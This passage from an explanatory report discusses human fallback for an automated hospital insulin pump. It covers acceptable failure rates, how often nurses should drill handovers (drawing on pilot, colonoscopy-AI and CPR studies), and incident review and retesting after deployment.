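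The hospital can run thousands of trials of the software with synthetic patients, but it can't run that many with nurses. It will therefore know much less about its staff's failure rate than about the software's, and it makes sense to rely on fallback to compensate for that uncertainty. If nurses miss 5% of handovers and fallback independently fails in 1% of those, both fail in 1 handover in 2,000. The failures would not be independent if a power cut both silenced the alarm and stopped the pump.

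Someone has to decide beforehand what failure rate is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers judge whether a driverless car's risk is acceptable, while its occupants and other road users bear that risk. They want developers to document the basis for that judgement. Official testing requirements do not always set an acceptable failure rate. *Statement 27*, part of the Australian government's AI requirements for its agencies, requires agencies to test that human oversight and control work, and to check that logs record who made a change, when, and in which version of the system. It sets no pass rate or number of trials.

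### How often to drill

The FDA lists skill degradation among the hazards of automated devices. Hawkins and colleagues explain that it matters for handovers because operators get little practice when handovers are rare, and the ones that do occur tend to come in situations that demand more skill than usual.

People seem to lose some skills sooner than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without the automation. A pump drill in which nurses only change the rate would therefore train the skill they are least likely to forget. Nurses also need to practise working out why the software stopped.

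Skills may also decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

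Neither study compares drill intervals. Anderson and colleagues (2019) compared them for resuscitation in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigning nurses to short practice sessions every month or every 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, respectively. Chest compressions are a physical skill with immediate feedback, so these intervals may not suit a handover that depends mostly on diagnosis. The result is still a good reason to doubt that annual training is enough.

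On a ward with 40 nurses, a 15-minute drill takes 40 hours of staff time a year if held quarterly and 120 hours if held monthly. A hospital could start with quarterly drills and test a few nurses without notice one, two and three months after their last drill. If the results are clearly worse by the third month, three months is too long between drills. Nurses who handle real handovers every week probably need fewer drills, though they may need practice with handovers that have rare causes.

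### After the pump is in use

SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the hospital needs its own process afterwards. The University of York advises hospitals to review handover incidents as part of their existing safety management. The most practical result of a review is a new test. ISO/IEC TS 8200 includes retrospective validation, and incident records are an obvious source of data for it.

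The manufacturer should run all the tests again whenever the software changes, or when a supplier changes a component such as the glucose sensor. The hospital should repeat its dry runs if staffing or the ward layout changes, because a time limit that worked with one nurse for two patients may not work with one for four. It should also treat near misses the same way as incidents. If a nurse accepts at minute 14 and the patient's blood sugar stops falling at 4.1, nobody has been harmed, but the hospital has learned that its time limit leaves almost no margin.
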